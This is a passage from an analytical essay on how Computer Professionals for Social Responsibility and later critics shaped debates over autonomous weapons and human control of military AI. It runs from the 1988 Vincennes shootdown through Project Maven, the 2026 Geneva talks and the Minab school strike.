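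Gray's general argument is less persuasive. In his 1998 essay, he appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that certain formal systems must be incomplete or contradictory, and to the uncertainty principle in physics. Neither result can be used to work out whether a radar can follow an aeroplane. He also wrote that the US military had been trying to apply AI to battle since the 1970s "with no success". That is out of date, because armed forces now use AI to help choose targets.

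Gray made a better argument in *War and Information Technology*, a piece written for CPSR's website around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He insisted that a weapon system includes the people who operate it, so if it fails because of "human error", the whole system has still failed, including its computers. His main example was the American cruiser USS Vincennes.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

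On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Rochlin's *Iran Air 655*, the Navy had sent the ship that morning to investigate another American warship's report of attacks by small armed Iranian boats. One of the cruiser's helicopters came under fire, and the captain engaged the boats. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas during the fight.

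The Vincennes carried Aegis, the most advanced ship defence in the world. *Moths to the Flame* puts the cost of its electronics at 600 million dollars. Aegis could assign missiles and guns to dozens of targets and track them while it waited for an order to fire. In an all-out attack the captain could give it complete control, but he had not done so on this occasion. The Navy's inquiry found that the crew had misread largely correct data. The airliner was climbing, but officers reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain authorised two missiles.

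This case is hard to square with blaming the computer, and also with CPSR's remedy of leaving the decision to people, since people did make the decision here.

Gray answered by listing everything else that had gone wrong. The displays were badly designed. The crew had trained only for battles with the Soviet fleet, and they misread their screens to fit the attack they expected, an error known as scenario fulfilment. Other American ships had identified the flight correctly, but the Vincennes was in charge because it had the best computers. Gray also blamed the doctrine behind the training, the ship's mission, and American support for Iraq.

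James Nugent replied to Gray on the same page that Aegis had done exactly what it was supposed to do and that a string of human mistakes had caused the disaster. He accepted Gray's points about the displays and the training but rejected the claim that the captain had fired because he could not trust his short-range guns. Naval doctrine was to stop an attacker as far away as possible, so the captain would have used long-range missiles first even if every gun had worked perfectly.

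Nugent is convincing about the guns. On the larger question, he and Gray were closer than their tone suggests, since both thought that the crew had received good data through poor displays and had never practised for such a situation. Gray's definition explains why it would be a mistake to certify Aegis as sound and tell the next crew to be more careful. But it lists the causes without ranking them, even though a designer can improve a display and can't change American policy towards Iraq.

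Edwards' idea also fits the case, although this application is not his own. A crew that had rehearsed only for war with the Soviet Union had learned to see the sea as a closed world, in which an unknown aircraft was probably an attacker. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the ship was in a real gunfight at the time and the officers did not need Cold War ideology to feel under attack.

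Haraway's manifesto came out three years before the shooting, but one sentence in it fits the case well: "Single vision produces worse illusions than double vision". The Navy had a second view of the flight, from the other ships, but gave command to the ship with the better computers. Her cyborg is less useful for assigning blame, because she wanted people to take responsibility for the machines they are joined to but did not say how to divide it among a captain, the officers who misread the screens and the engineers who designed them.

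## How far did these critics shape the debate over autonomous weapons?

CPSR and the Santa Cruz scholars influenced the debate over autonomous weapons, but less than the similarity between their arguments and later ones suggests. The clearest link is Lucy Suchman, who helped found CPSR and later argued against such weapons at the United Nations. Scholars of military AI also still draw on Edwards and Haraway. Much of the rest of the debate resembles what the critics wrote in the 1980s, but others could easily have reached the same conclusions on their own.

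An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon adopted almost the same definition in a 2012 directive, which also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Campaigners wanted a stricter standard, and in 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, began to promote "meaningful human control". This means that people must understand and control each use of force well enough to be answerable for it.

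Aegis would have met the definition of an autonomous weapon if the captain of the Vincennes had given it complete control. He kept the decision to fire, and his ship still shot down an airliner. Campaigners have cases like this in mind when they ask for more than just some human involvement in such decisions.

### Lucy Suchman's route from CPSR to Geneva

While she was active in CPSR, Suchman was studying how people at Xerox PARC struggled with a photocopier. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she argued that people use a plan as a rough guide and work out what to do from the circumstances, rather than carrying it out as a computer runs a program. She later moved to Lancaster University in England and joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow had founded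 this group in 2009 to press for limits on military robots.

In April 2016 Suchman spoke in Geneva to a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. She argued that distinguishing combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require attackers to do, takes an awareness of the situation that nobody can write out for a machine in advance.

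This is recognisably the reliability argument that she, Ornstein and Smith had made three decades earlier, but she now tied it to a legal duty. CPSR had worried mainly about a single catastrophic mistake, while the duty to distinguish applies to every attack, however small. The newer version keeps some of the old weakness, because today's systems learn to classify people from examples and don't need written rules. But whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a farmer may depend on what he is about to do, and a system can't work that out from examples of what rifles look like.

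Two years later Suchman joined a dispute over Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Thousands of Google employees objected to their company's work on the project. Suchman, Asaro and the computing scholar Lilly Irani wrote an open letter supporting the employees and warning that the project was a short step from drones that kill without meaningful human control. ICRAC published the letter, and more than a thousand researchers signed it. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

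The employees had begun their protest before the letter appeared, so they deserve most of the credit for Google's decision. Still, a founder of CPSR was again helping computer professionals use their expertise as grounds for refusing military work. Their refusal did not stop Maven. Other companies continued the work, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, became the project's best-known contractor.

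### Why CPSR did not lead the campaign

By the time ICRAC began, CPSR had spent most of two decades on other subjects. Finn and DuPont trace this change of focus to the end of the Cold War, when the organisation lost its most urgent cause and much of its income. Membership fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995. Executive director Gary Chapman left, and for some time CPSR could not afford to replace him.

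The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new and well-funded group that defended civil liberties online, then gave CPSR $275,000 for work on the same subject. It was the largest donation in CPSR's history. Few members had worked on online civil liberties before the grant, though the subject was not entirely new to CPSR. Chapman recalled that it had come in more or less by accident during the mid-1980s, when he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and good articles about it kept arriving.

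Several of the founders disliked the change. Terry Winograd pointed out in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were legal and social. He suggested splitting the organisation in two. Ornstein could not see how expertise in computers qualified CPSR to comment on most of these problems. Suchman observed that people had variously called the organisation's course "drift" and "development". Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk because armed forces still used computers after the Cold War ended.

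Johnson was right about that, but the new work had successes. CPSR had already applied its old argument to a national crime database that the FBI wanted to expand, warning of false matches and threats to privacy. The FBI dropped a plan to use the database to track people, including some it had not charged with any crime, and CPSR received public credit for the decision. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which still campaigns on privacy.

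CPSR had more institutional influence on privacy campaigning than on the campaign against autonomous weapons. None of the four people who founded ICRAC in 2009 came from the circle that had started CPSR, which by then had only a few years left. Suchman brought CPSR's argument to the weapons campaign as an individual.

### Who cites the critics?

Citations show a second line of influence, mainly among scholars. In "Imaginaries of Omniscience" (2022), Suchman examines the Pentagon's hope that AI will give commanders complete, up-to-date awareness of a theatre of war. She places this hope in the history of what Edwards called closed-world discourse and argues that the armed forces treat the ambiguities of life on the ground as noise to filter out. Antoine Bousquet's *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009) also draws on Edwards in its account of cybernetic warfare, in which armies try to run a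 war as a system of information and feedback.

Haraway's influence is more diffuse. Suchman's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) borrows her concept of figuration, the idea that images such as the cyborg help to shape the things they depict. "Human-Machine Autonomies" (2016), a chapter by Suchman and Jutta Weber in a book on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, treats autonomy as something that arises between people and machines, so that asking how much autonomy a weapon has by itself is misleading. This view follows from the feminist study of science that Haraway helped to create, and it reached at least some lawyers, because the book was partly for them.

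Lawyers and diplomats can argue for a ban without drawing on these critics. Asaro's "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), an influential early case for a treaty, rests on humanitarian and human rights law. He argues that a person must judge whether a killing is justified, and that nobody may delegate this judgement to an automatic process. CPSR's members had disagreed over whether to make a moral case of this kind or a technical one. Asaro's argument has the advantage that it would hold even if the weapons were perfectly reliable.

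Lawyers and diplomats debating autonomous weapons seem to cite Gray rarely. His readers are mostly other scholars of war and technology. That is understandable, since a negotiator drafting a rule about target selection has little use for a theory of how war has changed since 1945.

### Gray on Gaza

Gray has kept applying that theory to new wars. In 2024 he published an article in the journal *Teknokultura* on Israel's use of military AI, and then a book, *AI, Sacred Violence, and War* (2025). He argues that Israel's campaign in Gaza combines goals based on ancient religious entitlements with an irrational faith in technology.

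Three of the systems he discusses became widely known through *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication. According to its reporting, Gospel recommends buildings to attack, Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a marked man has gone home. Gray connects such systems to changes in the Israeli military's ethical code and innovation policy, which in his view have produced war crimes but not victory. He writes that the campaign includes ethnic cleansing and is "approaching genocide", an accusation Israel rejects.

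Gray's argument about victory comes from his earlier work. He thinks war today is about winning hearts and minds, so an army that generates targets faster is getting better at something that can't win the war. He also argues that postmodern war protects the profits and power of an American and Israeli military industry, which tests its products on Palestinians and advertises the fact. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the companies and their customers benefit from a war that never ends, the technology is working well for them, and it is unclear who is under the illusion that it can bring victory. Edwards' account of Igloo White suggests one answer, which is that the illusion was useful to the people who paid for the system.

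The journal published three reviews of the 2024 article as *Open Peer Review of article Vol.21 N.2*. All three reviewers were favourable, and one called the article a "timely and much-needed perspective". The first reviewer wanted Gray to be more specific about how the military collects data, what kinds it uses and how these lead to the AI's decisions. The second listed four quotations that lacked references and suggested a companion study of the technology and rhetoric of Hamas and other groups. The third asked for more on settler colonialism and for a proofread. Gray made some changes before publication.

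The first request matters most because, when a system wrongly marks a civilian as a militant, nobody can identify the cause without knowing what data it used. The software may have misread good information, the information may have been bad, or officers may have decided to accept many such mistakes. Gray mainly blames policy and belief. He may well be right, but if so, a more accurate Lavender would not help much, and the AI matters less than his title suggests.

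In a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. Intelligence officers had told *+972* that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. In both accounts a person reviews the target before a strike, but they disagree about how much that person does, which is the question the term "meaningful human control" was supposed to settle.

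### Arkin and King

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target. It also feels no fear or anger, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin even cites the Vincennes as evidence for his side, arguing that a robot might avoid the scenario fulfilment that led the crew to see an attack on their screens.

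Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", software that compares each planned attack with rules based on the laws of war and blocks those that break them. Smith's old objection applies directly, because the governor can only check the attack against the information it has. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, the attack may pass. Arkin could answer that a soldier with the same database would make the same mistake. He is right to compare robots with real soldiers, whose record is poor.

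There is still little evidence on whether military AI reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with the technology in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after American forces began using AI in targeting, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. The rise could have other causes, such as heavier bombing. Maven also advised people, whereas Arkin's robots would decide for themselves. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that more computing will make war more careful.

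Anthony King, a British sociologist of war, objects to the debate itself. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he argues that armed forces mainly use AI to process data for intelligence, planning and targeting, and that people will stay in command. He thinks talk of killer robots distracts from this and from the growing partnership between armed forces and technology companies.

King's point is a problem for a campaign focused on weapons that act alone, but less so for Gray, who had always treated the person and the machine as a single unit. The idea of the cyborg soldier is vague, but it covers an analyst who approves a list of targets, which the definition of an autonomous weapon does not.

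### The Geneva conference of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. The CCW held its review conference in Geneva that November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for machines that can kill without human control or accountability. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) also put support at around 100 countries, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

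The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft contained bracketed alternatives, including "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning it still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to these words too, and they were gone by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

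Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so its disappointment is unsurprising. The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The agreement keeps the subject on the agenda until 2028, but Russia and the United States can still veto binding rules then.

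*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its headline from an argument made at the talks. The argument is closer to Asaro's case than to CPSR's. Whether anyone can put a machine on trial does not depend on how reliable it is, so the argument will be as strong in 2028 as it is now. CPSR's concern with speed reappeared in a form its members might not have expected. ABC News quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complaining that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

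### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two days before the conference ended, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on their understanding. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

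These versions differ greatly. A drone that picks out and kills one soldier has made a military decision but hardly launched a major operation, so the first version would cover it and the others might not. Requiring a human to be involved is also a weak condition, which the captain of the Vincennes easily met. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found the agreement in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government has explained how it would work. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the two leaders agreed in Washington that September, including a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but does not mention human control of weapons.

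An earlier agreement came closer to what CPSR wanted. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was CPSR's main demand. There is no sign that either government got the idea from CPSR, and the false alarms of 1960 and 1980 would have been reason enough to adopt it.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month with the help of Maven, which by then combined intelligence and targeting in one system. On the first day, two American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

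The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, cites a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the internal review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Both could be true, because people can rely too much on software that works as designed.

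According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the basic error was that nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record after the site changed. This is very close to Smith's point about the Thule radar, whose model left out the moon. But people with paper maps have made the same mistake, so the error is weak evidence against AI in particular. Maven probably added speed, and an army that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has little time to recheck each one.

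Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "meaningful human control" was difficult because operators had very little time for review. Campaigners invented that phrase for autonomous weapons. Maven is not one if people approve its targets, so the phrase has spread well beyond its original use. A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not have protected the school.

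Feldstein also thought American leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. By July the US commander in the region was reportedly telling Washington that he had nearly run out of targets, but the war was still going on in November. Edwards had described the same confusion in the truck counts of Igloo White, and Gray has built much of his later work on it. Feldstein mentioned neither of them, and anyone who remembers the body counts of Vietnam could make the comparison without reading their work.

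Specialists disagree about the remedy. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls for analysts who know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is roughly what the officers did in June 1980. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and AI could repeat those assumptions faster. CPSR said little about checking results because a nuclear war might have left nobody to do it.
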